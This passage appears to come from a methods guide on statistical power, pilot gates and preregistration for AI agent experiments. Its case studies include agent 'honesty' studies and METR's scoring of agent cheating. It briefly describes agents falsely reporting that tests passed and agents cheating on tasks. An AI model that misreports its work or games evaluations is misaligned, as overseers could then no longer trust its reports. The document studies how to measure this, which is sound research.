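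The pilot tasks also need to resemble the rest. Otterson had the same model write tests for the same program five times from scratch, and the tests caught 29, 32, 35, 36 and 45 of 69 planted bugs. On another program, graph-guard, the tests caught 12 of 22 every time. Otterson had chosen graph-guard as the pilot for the first experiment, and anyone who measured variation only there would have found none.

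In the first experiment, each condition started from its own fresh set of tests, so a condition could have looked better only because it got a lucky set. In the second, Otterson saved each starting set and ran every condition from it. Agent researchers can do something similar by saving a partly finished rollout and continuing it under each condition, as long as the conditions differ only after that point.

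### How many rollouts the main run needs

Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, counting errors in either direction. For two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of rollouts needed in each condition is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

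The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Telling a 10 percent rate from a 20 percent rate takes 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196 rollouts per condition, which cost $361. Telling 2 percent from 4 percent takes about 1,140 rollouts per condition, which cost $2,098, even though the rate doubles in both cases.

| Rates to tell apart | Rollouts per condition | Cost of both conditions |
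|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 196 | $721 |
| 50% and 60% | 384 | $1,413 |
| 10% and 15% | 682 | $2,510 |
| 15% and 20% | 902 | $3,319 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | $4,195 |

These figures assume that every rollout is independent. If the two conditions use different tasks and run each task *k* times, the team has to multiply them by

1 + (*k* − 1) × between-task share of the variance

If half of the variance is between tasks, running each task five times raises the number of rollouts needed from 196 to 588. Using the same tasks in both conditions lowers the original 196 to 98, provided the effect is about the same on each task. The honesty study has only 500 rollouts per instruction for each model. To detect a drop in false reports from 20 to 15 percent within one model, it would need 902 rollouts per instruction on separate tasks, but about 451 on shared ones. Judge errors increase all of these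 numbers.

Small improvements on a fixed benchmark are expensive to confirm. At the median variation Bjarnason and colleagues saw between passes, detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes nine full passes per agent, or 4,500 rollouts. That would cost $8,280 per agent at $1.84 a rollout. A one-point gain takes 36 passes and $33,120, while a five-point gain takes two passes.

### Behavior that never appears

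Sometimes the behavior a team wants to study doesn't occur in the pilot at all. If its true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a simple upper bound:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / *n*

Finding no cases in 60 rollouts is consistent with a rate of up to 5 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes 300 rollouts with no cases, which cost $552, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 3,000, which cost $5,520.

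The bound is looser when the pilot repeats tasks. If the behavior depends entirely on the task, 60 rollouts of 20 tasks amount to only 20 separate observations, and the rate could be as high as 15 percent. A pilot also provides no evidence about kinds of tasks it left out.

For this reason, a clean pilot can't show that an agent is safe. *Pilot Studies*, guidance from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), makes the same point about treatments. Serious side effects are usually too rare to appear in a small pilot, so researchers who see none can't conclude that the treatment is safe.

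A pilot that finds few or no false reports may be a good reason to redesign the study. If false reports occur in 1 percent of rollouts, showing that a new instruction halves the rate would take about 4,670 rollouts per condition and cost more than $17,000. The team would do better to find tasks where agents give false reports more often.

### Why the pilot's effect is a poor guide

NCCIH advises against using the difference between a pilot's conditions to plan the main run, because an effect measured in so few cases is unstable. If the pilot overestimates the effect, the main study will be too small to detect the real one, while an underestimate may lead researchers to abandon a good idea or plan a study too expensive to fund.

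Suppose the true rates are 10 and 20 percent, and a pilot runs 30 rollouts in each condition. The pilot has about an 18 percent chance of showing a difference of at least 20 points, twice the real one. A team that saw 10 and 30 percent would plan for 59 rollouts per condition instead of 196, and would then have only a 34 percent chance of detecting the real difference. The pilot also has an 18 percent chance of showing no difference, or one in the wrong direction.

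The engineer who tested guide files came close to making this mistake. In the first five runs of each condition on the harder task, the agent read an average of 9,387 new tokens without the files and 5,444 with them, or 42 percent fewer. The engineer later ran five more without the files, and those averaged 4,620. The two groups of runs without the files differed by more than the apparent effect of adding them. Given the variation in those ten runs, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 42 percent reduction would require about 40 runs per condition, and a 20 percent reduction would require about 175.

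NCCIH recommends basing the sample size on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For a treatment, that is the smallest improvement that would lead doctors to change what they do. In the honesty study, the team could ask the people who would use the new instruction how large a drop in false reports would persuade them to adopt it. If they say five points, the study should be large enough to detect a five-point drop, whatever effect the pilot showed.

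The pilot is still useful for estimating variation if the team allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variation depends on the rate. If 6 of 60 pilot reports are false, the measured rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 5 and 20 percent. Detecting a drop of five percentage points takes 431 rollouts per condition if the starting rate is 10 percent and 902 if it is 20 percent. Planning for the higher number is safer, and if the team can't run that many, it's better to find out before the main run.

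For an outcome such as token use, the team can multiply the standard deviation from a ten-run pilot by 1.29 before calculating how many runs the experiment needs. If the data follow a normal distribution, the result is at least as large as the true standard deviation about 80 percent of the time. For the engineer's 42 percent saving, this increases the requirement from 40 runs per condition to 67. Token counts are usually more lopsided than a normal distribution, so even 67 may be too few.

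Sometimes the pilot shows that there is a better outcome to measure. In the next experiment, the engineer will record whether the agent opens a large file in full, because that decision caused most of the variation in cost.

### Can 50 tasks show that an intervention does harm?

One recent proposal uses a pilot to decide whether an intervention works, which is more than NCCIH would allow. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way of making agents more reliable. A second, smaller model, called a critic, watches the agent and predicts whether it will fail. If failure seems likely, the system either undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning to its input.

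The critic predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it assigned the failing one the higher risk score 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, undoing actions cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64 to 38 percent, while changing another model's score by less than two points.

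An accurate critic can do this because it interrupts runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues call the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues *r*, and the share of successful tasks that it ruins *d*. If the agent fails at a fraction *p* of tasks without help, then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

The intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). This formula does not depend directly on the critic's accuracy.

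A high AUROC can also overstate how well a critic detects when a particular run goes wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a critic can score well just by recognizing hard tasks. It cites a predictor that reached 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified using only facts known before the agent started.

Vasudev and colleagues therefore propose a pilot that runs 50 tasks (50 to 100 in their practical guidelines) with and without the intervention. The team running the pilot estimates *p*, *r* and *d*, and goes ahead only if *p* is above the threshold by a safe margin. They say the test correctly predicted the results across their benchmarks, but the only pilot they report was on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores where agents usually fail. Qwen-3-8B failed at 89 percent of the tasks in that pilot. The intervention rescued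 about 12 percent of the failures and ruined about 56 percent of the successes, which puts the threshold at 82 percent. The failure rate was above the threshold, so the intervention was predicted to help.

Undoing actions also helped in the full run of 202 tasks, but by less than in the pilot, where it raised the success rate by 4.7 points. The full run's table of results shows a gain of one or two points, although the text repeats the 4.7 figure. Without any intervention, the success rate was 10.7 percent in the pilot and 5.8 percent in the full run.

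The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 pairs of rollouts, three for each task, in which the intervention turned 16 failures into successes and 9 successes into failures. If the intervention made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 23 percent of the time, even if every pair were independent. The evidence for the prediction was therefore weak, even though the prediction was right.

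The losses on HotPotQA and GAIA were measured in the full experiments, and no pilot predicted them. GAIA had only 30 tasks, fewer than the recommended pilot. Vasudev and colleagues show that their formula accounts for the losses, but it would match any result because it rearranges the counts from the same experiments. For MiniMax-M2.1, the text reports that the intervention ruined successes at 7.3 times the rate at which it rescued failures, while the counts in the appendix give a ratio of about 2.9. Both ratios put the threshold above 70 percent, far higher than the model's 36 percent failure rate on HotPotQA, so either would have been a reason not to intervene.

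A 50-task pilot would very probably have caught a 26-point fall. If the true success rates were 64 and 38 percent, it would almost always show a loss, and the loss would be statistically significant about three times in four. The pilot would be much less reliable for Qwen-3-8B, which lost only 2.3 points on HotPotQA in its best setting. It would have roughly a 30 percent chance of showing an improvement, so it couldn't settle whether such a small effect is good or bad.

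Even a small sample of transcripts would have been informative. Every ruined HotPotQA run had been correct within its first two steps, before the critic interrupted. In one, the agent immediately gave the right answer to a question about a Cantonese slang term, "Gweilo". After three interruptions, it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling and failed. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent, which a team would notice after reading a handful of transcripts.

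## Writing the pass and stop rules in advance

A team that has spent a month building an experiment will be tempted to pass a judge check or pilot that narrowly fails, for example by treating 15 correct labels out of 20 as close enough to 16. A rule written beforehand prevents this only if it states what the team will measure and what it will do about every possible result.

### The parts of a gate

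A gate starts with a question the check can answer, such as whether the judge can recognize a false report. It needs a measurement, described in enough detail that a stranger could repeat it, and a threshold for the result. Every possible result must lead to an action, usually going ahead, repairing the setup and testing it once more, narrowing the study's claim, or stopping. The gate also needs a spending limit, because a team can otherwise keep repairing a judge for months. Somebody or something also has to carry out the decision, preferably not the researcher who most wants the study to go ahead.

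Here is a complete gate for the honesty study, after the team has replaced its judge:

| Part | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the new judge tell true closing reports from false ones well enough to compare instructions? |
| Measurement | People label old transcripts until they have 50 true reports and 50 false ones, leaving out any that the team used to write the judge's prompt. The judge then labels the same 100. Its model version and prompt stay fixed, and a missing answer counts as wrong. |
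| Threshold | At least 40 of 50 correct for each kind of report |
| Go | Both counts are 40 or more. The team starts the main run. |
| Repair and retest once | Both counts are at least 30, but one or both are below 40. The team changes the judge's prompt or model and repeats the measurement on 100 new transcripts. |
| Narrow the claim | Either count is below 30, or below 40 on the retest, but at least 3 of 60 randomly chosen old reports falsely say that the tests passed. The team drops the judge and studies only those statements, which a program can check against the test log. |
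| Stop | The judge fails in the same way, and fewer than 3 of the 60 reports contain such a statement. The team posts the result and ends the study. |
| Spending limit | $2,000 and three weeks, including any repair. If either runs out, the judge has failed. |
| Decision | A script reads the counts and prints the action. A colleague outside the team checks the counts and controls the account that pays for the main run. |

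The judge has to meet the passing score separately for true reports and for false ones. A judge that correctly labels 49 of the 50 true reports and 33 of the 50 false ones would score 82 out of 100 overall and still miss about a third of the false reports.

The threshold of 3 in 60 keeps the team from studying something too rare to measure. If 10 percent of reports falsely say that the tests passed, a random sample of 60 will include at least three of them about 95 percent of the time. If only 1 percent do, it will include at least three about 2 percent of the time.

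Before relying on the script, the team should test it on made-up counts to confirm that each one leads to exactly one action, since at least one published rule included an outcome that no code could produce.

### How a threshold sets the error rates

The pass mark and the number of labels together determine how often a gate makes each kind of error. This table shows how often judges of different quality pass, assuming that their mistakes are independent:

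| Rule | Judge right 90% of the time | Right 80% | Right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 14 of 20 | 99.8% | 91% | 61% |
| At least 16 of 20 | 96% | 63% | 24% |
| At least 18 of 20 | 68% | 21% | 4% |
| At least 40 of 50 | 99% | 58% | 8% |
| At least 80 of 100 | 99.9% | 56% | 2% |

With 20 labels, the team can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Raising the pass mark from 16 to 18 cuts the chance of passing a 70 percent judge from 24 to 4 percent, but it also rejects about a third of 90 percent judges. Using 100 labels with the original 80 percent mark makes both errors less likely.

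More labels don't help much when a judge's accuracy is equal to the pass mark. A judge that is 80 percent accurate passes the 80-of-100 rule more than half the time. If 80 percent isn't good enough for the study, the pass mark has to be higher. With a pass mark of 87 of 100, a judge that is 80 percent accurate would pass only 5 percent of the time, and one that is 90 percent accurate would pass 88 percent of the time.

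How accurate the judge must be depends on how many rollouts the team can run in the main experiment. If the judge is right 85 percent of the time on both kinds of report, the measured difference between instructions will be 70 percent of the real one, and the team will need about twice as many rollouts to detect it. If the team can't run that many, it needs a more accurate judge.

Retests weaken a threshold. Suppose a judge is right 70 percent of the time, and a team keeps changing its prompt without making it more accurate, testing it on 20 new transcripts each time. The chance that it has passed the 16-of-20 rule at least once is 24 percent after one test, 42 percent after two and 56 percent after three. The example gate therefore allows only one retest and sets stricter pass marks. Even with the retest, a judge that is right 70 percent of the time on both kinds of report has only about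 a 1 percent chance of passing.

### Go, amend or stop

Clinical pilots often have three zones instead of a single cutoff. The trial goes ahead if the pilot's result is above an upper mark and stops if it is below a lower one. If the result is in between, the investigators change something first. In the family-doctor pilot, 24 percent of practices agreed to take part. With a lower mark of, say, 15 percent, that result would have fallen in the middle zone, which matches what the investigators did.

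Three zones suit small samples because a small sample can't separate results that are close together. If a judge gets 15 of 20 labels right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 percent. Getting 16 right is hardly better evidence, yet a single cutoff stops one study and approves the other. Suppose the team instead goes ahead with 17 or more correct labels, amends with 13 to 16, and stops with 12 or fewer:

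| Judge's true accuracy | Go | Amend | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 13% | less than 0.1% |
| 70% | 11% | 67% | 23% |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

The gate now almost never stops a good judge or passes one that guesses. It sends most mediocre judges to the middle zone, so a lot depends on what happens there.

The rule can specify how the experiment will change in response to pilot results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, gives the example of a pilot that checks whether tasks are too hard or too easy. If accuracy is below 20 percent, the researchers add 500 tokens of context to each task. If it is above 90 percent, they switch to harder tasks from a backup set.

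### Scoring rules belong in the gate

A threshold means little if the team can change how it calculates the score. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

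The way a team scores cheating can greatly change an agent's measured performance. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 71 percent if the team excludes those attempts, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The effect on a time horizon can be much larger. If success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in scoring greatly changes the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

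Less dramatic choices can also reverse a result. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds. In one scaffold, which let the model reason and use tools in a loop, Gemini 3 Pro gave more answers that the scoring program couldn't read. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the model looked 1.6 percentage points less safe in the scaffold than when tested directly if unreadable answers were counted as unsafe, but 0.6 points safer if they were left out. Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keyword instead of with a judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

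The gate's rules should therefore define cheating, name who decides whether it happened, and state how the team will score it. They should do the same for crashes, refusals and cut-off answers. In the honesty study, for instance, the team has to decide whether a crashed rollout with no closing report counts as honest, dishonest or missing.

### Freezing and amending the plan

To show that nobody has changed the plan, a team can compute a hash of the document, a short string that software derives from its contents. Changing even a comma changes the hash. The team sends the hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date. Anyone who later receives the document can confirm that it existed in that form on that day. Posting the plan to a public registry provides the same proof with less effort. A dated entry in the team's own code repository is weaker evidence, because the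 team can rewrite the repository's history.

None of this proves that the data didn't exist yet, or that the team didn't freeze several plans and reveal only the one that worked. It also doesn't prevent mistakes in the plan.

Sakib (2026) froze the plan for *Luck Is Not Skill* on September 8, 2026, with timestamps from two services. The study trained a small tool-using agent to test whether it learns better when all its attempts at a task face the same random faults, such as a failed tool call. The plan called for measuring copies of the model saved at five points during a pilot run, but the pilot had kept only the last two.

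Sakib corrected this with an amendment that added a second training run with all five copies. Sakib identified the one hypothesis it affected and disclosed already knowing the pilot's results, though the other training runs hadn't started. Beyond correcting the mistake, the amendment also changed some of the calculations. A short script that looked for every file named in the plan would have found the problem before the freeze.

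The frozen rules still limited what Sakib could claim. To count as better learning, the improvement had to average at least 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and be positive in all three pairs of training runs. Under tool faults it averaged 0.037, but one pair was at −0.002, so the result missed the criterion. Under a rule written afterward, 0.037 could easily have counted as a success. Another registered rule then required the paper to make a narrower claim about when the method helps.

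That criterion was strict. An effect with an 80 percent chance of appearing in each pair has only a 51 percent chance of appearing in all three. With so few runs, missing the criterion is weak evidence that the method doesn't work.

Pilot data should also stay out of the final analysis. If a team chooses the instruction that did best in a pilot and then counts those rollouts in the result, any luck that got the instruction chosen also inflates the result. Gringras used about 5 percent of the cases, roughly 130 per configuration, for an engineering pilot to check the software, then discarded them. Sakib kept the finished pilot as one of 14 training runs and disclosed this. The pair that included the pilot improved by 0.054, which helped raise the average.

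Gringras also ran small exploratory tests, with 50 cases per condition, that shaped the hypotheses for a later stage of the study. Gringras disclosed this and acknowledged that it makes the later results a weaker test of those hypotheses. The plan for that stage called for new test items, but all 600 came from the main dataset, and Gringras reported the results without running the planned statistical tests. Readers can see these departures because the plan is public.

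One of the benchmarks had a more basic problem. Gringras had registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but they turned out to be factual questions about AI models, such as whether a model uses self-attention. Gringras added real sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a comparison task with no safety content. Reading ten of the original questions before registering them would probably have revealed the mistake.

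Freezing the rules matters most when a definition turns out to be wrong. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent repeatedly edited a signup website while a simulator counted how many visitors signed up. The study compared several ways of deciding which edits to keep. Its main measure was the share of accepted edits that brought no progress, defined in the draft plan as edits that changed signups by exactly zero.

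None of the accepted edits did that. The useless ones all reduced signups, so under the draft definition every method had a perfect score and the main hypothesis was undecidable. Park and Choi changed the definition to "zero or below". Now 56 percent of the edits accepted on the agent's own word counted as no progress, compared with none when the simulator decided, and the hypothesis passed its threshold of 20 percentage points. (The simulator's score was zero by design, because it accepted only edits that increased signups.)

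The new definition makes more sense because losing signups is worse than leaving them unchanged. But the change turned an undecidable result into a positive one, and Park and Choi had never completed the freeze their plan required. They disclosed both facts, reported the results under both definitions and called the study exploratory. Running the analysis on made-up data that included a harmful edit would have exposed the bad definition before the experiment.

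### Vaccaro's case for preregistration

Vaccaro argues that preregistration should be standard for experiments with AI agents because researchers have many choices to make and can try each option cheaply. Studies of people also involve many choices, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try them all. Ordinary machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but fixed test sets and scoring leave fewer choices. With AI agents, a researcher can try another prompt, model or exclusion rule in seconds and never report it.

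To show how much this can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the initial number and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions

On Vaccaro's scale, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ran from below zero to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick results showing that models are anchored like people, aren't anchored at all, or move away from the initial number.

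Some of this spread may be real, because a model could be anchored on one question but not another. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and doesn't claim to know whether models are anchored. The simulation shows that a researcher could find a preferred answer, but it doesn't show that researchers often do.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template register the exact model version and settings, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test, and the rules for excluding or retrying answers. If a model grades the answers, they also register its version and prompt. If they plan to check the result on several models, they must list all the models beforehand and report the result for each.

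In the template, the researcher also reports the history of the pilot: how many prompts they tried, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts before registering one is often legitimate, but readers need to know about it because the chosen prompt may have done well only by luck. Testing that prompt again, only on new data, removes the problem.

Vaccaro answers several objections to preregistration. Horton and colleagues argue that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easier to search for a result, which makes preregistration more necessary. Another objection is that researchers can search first and register only what worked. The pilot history addresses this, although a dishonest researcher can lie about it. Publishing the code doesn't solve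 the problem, because it shows only the version the researcher kept.

A team won't casually repeat an $11,000 run of long rollouts to get a better answer. But once it has the 6,000 transcripts, it can reword the judge's prompt or change the exclusion rules for much less, so it most needs to settle those choices in advance. The evidence that preregistration works comes mainly from psychology, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Vaccaro doesn't test whether the template has the same effect on AI research.

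### Preregistering for the next model

A stricter proposal is to run the final test on a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register the analysis and a list of future models that would qualify. When the first of those comes out, they run the registered experiment on it. They can't have tuned their prompts to that model, and a prompt that happened to produce a false result on one model often won't do so on the next.

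The proposal was tested on two tasks with known correct results, in which language models label data for a statistical analysis. Across 20 models and 11 ways of setting up the analysis, it would have stopped a false result from carrying over about 73 percent of the time. In a preregistered test on a newly released model, six of the seven setups that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on the new model. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the broader test suggests that about a quarter of false results would still get through.

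Agent studies are harder to repeat on a new model. The new model may solve nearly every task, leaving few failures for it to report honestly or dishonestly, or it may cost several times as much per rollout. Its reports may also be harder for the judge to label. The team would have to repeat the judge check and the pilot on the new model, with the same registered thresholds, before paying for the main run. A result that doesn't carry over may still be true of the old model, because an instruction may have made that model more honest and have no effect on the new one.

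## Studies that a gate stopped or changed

Five preprints from 2026 show what researchers did when a gate failed. In one, a free check stopped an experiment that would have cost about $205. In others, researchers redesigned the next stage, narrowed their claims or trained for twice as long. Only two of the five are about language-model agents, but the researchers in the other three faced the same decisions about when to stop.

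### Pinto's steering study

*Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) and the longer version that later replaced it contain the most detailed record. Researchers usually choose the strength of activation steering (the size of the vector they add) in single-turn chat. Pinto tested whether the same strength has the same effect when the model works as an agent.

Each model received the same requests as ordinary chat messages and inside a simple scaffold whose tools always returned the same values. In the longer version, Pinto measured behavior at several strengths in each setting and estimated the strength that produced half of the full effect. That strength was higher in the agent setting for one of the five models, lower for three, and not clearly different for the fifth. A strength chosen in chat can therefore be too weak or too strong for an agent.

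An AI system wrote the preregistrations, built the measuring tools, launched the runs and compared the results with the registered rules. Pinto chose the questions, set limits on scope and cost, and decided what to claim. This division of work helps explain how one researcher could register 47 designs and 299 decision rules.

The chat gate, with its 25-point minimum, came first. The first version of the study divided the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat, a ratio that is unreliable when the chat effect is tiny. With 200 requests, a two-point effect is only four changed answers. If steering changed four answers in chat and eight in the agent setting, the ratio of 2 could easily be luck, whereas the same ratio from 60 and 120 changed answers would be good evidence that steering was stronger in the agent setting.

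When a family failed, Pinto didn't retest it at a higher steering strength. If a model shows a behavior 20 percent of the time, the rate can't fall by 25 points, however strongly researchers steer the model.

The registered gate also required the steering vector to change behavior more than random vectors of the same size did, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model's answers. The software checked whether each family met both conditions, but no later step used the result. Pinto admitted families on the 25-point condition alone and found the mistake in a later audit.

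Applying the missing condition afterward would have removed one combination of model and behavior, and which one depended on how Pinto scored the answers. None of the results that showed a clear shift would have changed, but Pinto could know that only after the runs were over. A team can check for this kind of mistake beforehand by giving the gate a made-up family that meets the first condition and fails the second. If that family passes, the second condition isn't working.

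Another rule required data from at least five strengths, covering at least a fourfold range, in both settings to estimate a halfway strength. Pinto applied it to all 349,843 records from the first version of the study, to see whether reanalyzing them could replace some of the new runs. Of 25 combinations with several strengths in both settings, only one met the rule, and Pinto had already published the result for that one.

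One other combination was a single strength short of meeting the rule in the agent setting. The behavior fell from 72 percent at strength 4 to zero at strength 8, with no measurements in between. A new measurement at strength 20 would have satisfied the rule without helping to locate the halfway point, and Pinto left the combination out.

### The $205 experiment that never ran

Pinto found that the halfway strength shifted between chat and agent, but not why it shifted. One possible cause was the format of the scaffold, meaning the structured text with instructions for how the model should think, call a tool and read the result. Pinto planned to edit this format while keeping the task information the same, and see whether the halfway strength moved. The agent rollouts would have cost about $205.

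The edits were useful only if they left the task information intact, and Pinto needed a measurement that could rank them. A free gate used forward passes to test whether a measurement could do this in six cases, each a combination of a model family and a point at which Pinto took the measurement. The measurement couldn't rank the edits in any of them. The registered rule therefore ruled out a launch, and the planning software didn't start the run.

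Pinto had also tested a placebo edit, which changed the text without adding or removing content. In each of the six cases, the placebo helped show whether the failure came from an incomplete reference list, which the gate used for comparison, or from edits that had removed information. A better reference list could fix only the first problem in the next attempt.

Because the gate failed, Pinto also calculated whether the planned experiment could have reached its registered conclusion, and found that it couldn't have with the design Pinto could afford. Pinto made this calculation after seeing all six results, so it explains the failure only in hindsight. Removing some of the scaffold's markers also changed how the software scored the behavior, which left fewer possible edits than Pinto had assumed.

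Pinto then considered a smaller experiment to test only whether the format mattered. It needed usable measurements from at least two model families, but no combination of the six cases provided them under the registered rule. Pinto tried four repairs to the reference list, and under the stricter way of counting, each gave usable measurements from exactly one family.

Pinto could get two families only by counting just the first measurement point, where two families passed with every repair and every way of counting. Pinto declined to do this because the preregistration hadn't singled out that point. The preregistration was meant to prevent choosing a point after seeing that it gave the desired answer.

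Not running the experiment was a strict decision, since it would have cost only $205. Even a 10 percent chance of a clear result would have justified the expense if that result was worth more than $2,050. But without a measurement that could rank the edits, Pinto might have had to choose among several explanations for whatever the experiment found. The decision also left the paper without a direct test of what causes the shift.

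Pinto could still test the rejected reading as a hypothesis on new model families, after registering the first measurement point as the only one that counts. This may be worth trying because the measurement problem appeared in models from around 2024, and the one newer model Pinto checked behaved differently.

### A gate after the spending

Another of Pinto's gates came too late to save any money. When an agent takes several turns, software can store the model's intermediate calculations and reuse them on the next turn. Other researchers had suggested that this reuse interferes with steering, so Pinto recalculated everything on every turn in the main runs. To measure how much reuse mattered, Pinto then ran one combination of model and behavior both ways, with 7,400 rollouts each.

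After all 14,800 rollouts had finished, a gate compared the lists of test items from the two sets of runs. The registered rule required identical lists, but one had 199 items and the other had 200. Pinto therefore left the main questions unanswered and claimed only that the earlier results didn't involve reuse.

The rule protected the comparison from mismatched data, but it was probably too strict. One missing item in 200 is unlikely to change the result much, and Pinto could have compared the 199 shared items. That would have been legitimate only if the rule had allowed it in advance, for example by letting Pinto drop any item missing from either list and continue if at least 195 remained.

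A pilot probably wouldn't have exposed the problem. If one particular item in 200 was going to drop out, a pilot with ten random items would have had only a 5 percent chance of including it. The team could have found the weakness in the rule more easily by testing it on made-up lists with one item missing, then asking whether stopping was the right response.

### Outcomes that no code could produce

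A registered rule might have two outcomes, such as "the effect is real" and "the effect is not real". If the analysis code can't report the second, the rule can't count against the researcher's hypothesis, whatever the data show. Pinto checked for this by searching the code for every outcome named in the 299 rules. The rules used 569 different labels, but Pinto excluded 41 that were ordinary words, such as "pass", because they would turn up in any code.

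In studies that had already finished, the search found 12 outcomes that no code could report. Eight had acceptable explanations. For example, three of the eight belonged to a study's second stage, which never ran because the first stage had failed two of its three limits.

The other four were the two outcomes of each of two rules in the study of stored calculations. The code for applying these rules didn't exist, so none of the four outcomes could occur. Pinto then wrote the code, and both results matched the registered predictions. But Pinto had already seen the data and acknowledged that this wasn't a blind test.

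At first, the search program matched so loosely that it counted all 40 outcomes then missing from the code as present and reported no problems. Pinto made the matching stricter and tested the program on 170 outcomes that the code had definitely reported before, and it found all 170. Finding a label in the code still doesn't prove that the line containing it will ever run.

Pinto found a similar weakness in seven of the project's other automatic checks, which gave the same answer whatever data they received. Running the checks on made-up data, like the counts for testing the honesty study's script, would expose both kinds of fault.

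### Failures that changed the next stage

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xining Xun used failed gates to decide what to try next. Xun studied a tiny language model, with 25.7 million parameters, that answered questions about cause and effect. Xun had previously found that the model's activations contained information about the correct causal effect, but that the model did not use it when answering. In the new study, Xun tried to make the model use it.

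Before trying, Xun set three gates:

| What Xun checked | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the information in the activations was measurably linked to the model's answers | At least 25 of 50 test cases | 11 |
| Whether the model represented two kinds of evidence in similar ways | Similarity of at least 0.7 | About 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Whether a detector trained on familiar cases also worked on unfamiliar ones | A minimum score on unfamiliar cases | 0.366 at worst, where guessing scores 0.5 |

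All three failed, although the detector had scored 0.962 on familiar cases. Xun concluded that reading the information out of the model wouldn't be enough, and that the next stage would have to change the activations directly. That meant first finding where to change them. Replacing the activations at the best location restored 89 percent of the missing behavior, but the replacements had to be copied from a version of the problem in which the model already behaved correctly.

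Xun then built a system that could work without such a copy. When a detector flagged that the model needed help, the system added a vector to the model's activations. During calibration, the detector never flagged a validation case that needed no help. In the final test, it flagged about 7 percent of such cases and none of the 2,400 outputs that did need help.

In the first note on this result, Xun wrongly recorded that the added vector had disturbed the model's behavior without improving it. The individual records showed that the system had never added the vector to those outputs. Xun then registered a new experiment that removed the detector and added a vector every time. The main measure of error fell from 0.38 to 0.26, still far above the target of 0.08.

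A rule written before that experiment then prevented a planned follow-up, because there was no successful intervention to build on. This was the only one of Xun's gates that ended a line of work. The first three changed its direction, and a research program can go on indefinitely if every failure leads to another design. Little money was at stake, since the experiments after the first three gates took 4.22 hours in total on one consumer graphics processor.

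A calibration step can also make a study more expensive. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents, which were not language models, to solve grid-world puzzles by trial and error. Metoyer searched for extra rewards, such as a bonus for picking up an object, that would help the agents learn.

Before the search, Metoyer tested seven candidate tasks by running two simple training methods five times each on every task, for 70 training runs in total. A task was too easy if the better method's average success rate over training was above 85 percent. Tasks reserved for the final test also had to reach at least 5 percent. Metoyer rejected four of the seven tasks, two as too easy and two as too hard.

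The same runs showed no significant difference between the two methods after one million training steps, so Metoyer set the training length for the search at two million. The search and the check of its best candidates took 1,560 runs, so doubling the length added roughly 1.6 billion steps. Shorter runs might have missed differences between rewards. In the final runs, the two methods differed on one task, with average success rates of 60 and 29 percent. That could be because of the longer training or because Metoyer used 20 runs per method instead of five.

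The limits on difficulty were less reliable. Metoyer kept one task for the final test at 5.3 percent and rejected another at 4.5 percent. Judging by how much the later runs varied on the first task, a five-run average would typically be off by about 1.6 points, twice the gap between the two tasks. With different random starting points, Metoyer could easily have chosen the other task. The choice mattered because the claim that the rewards work on new tasks depends on the one task left for the final test.

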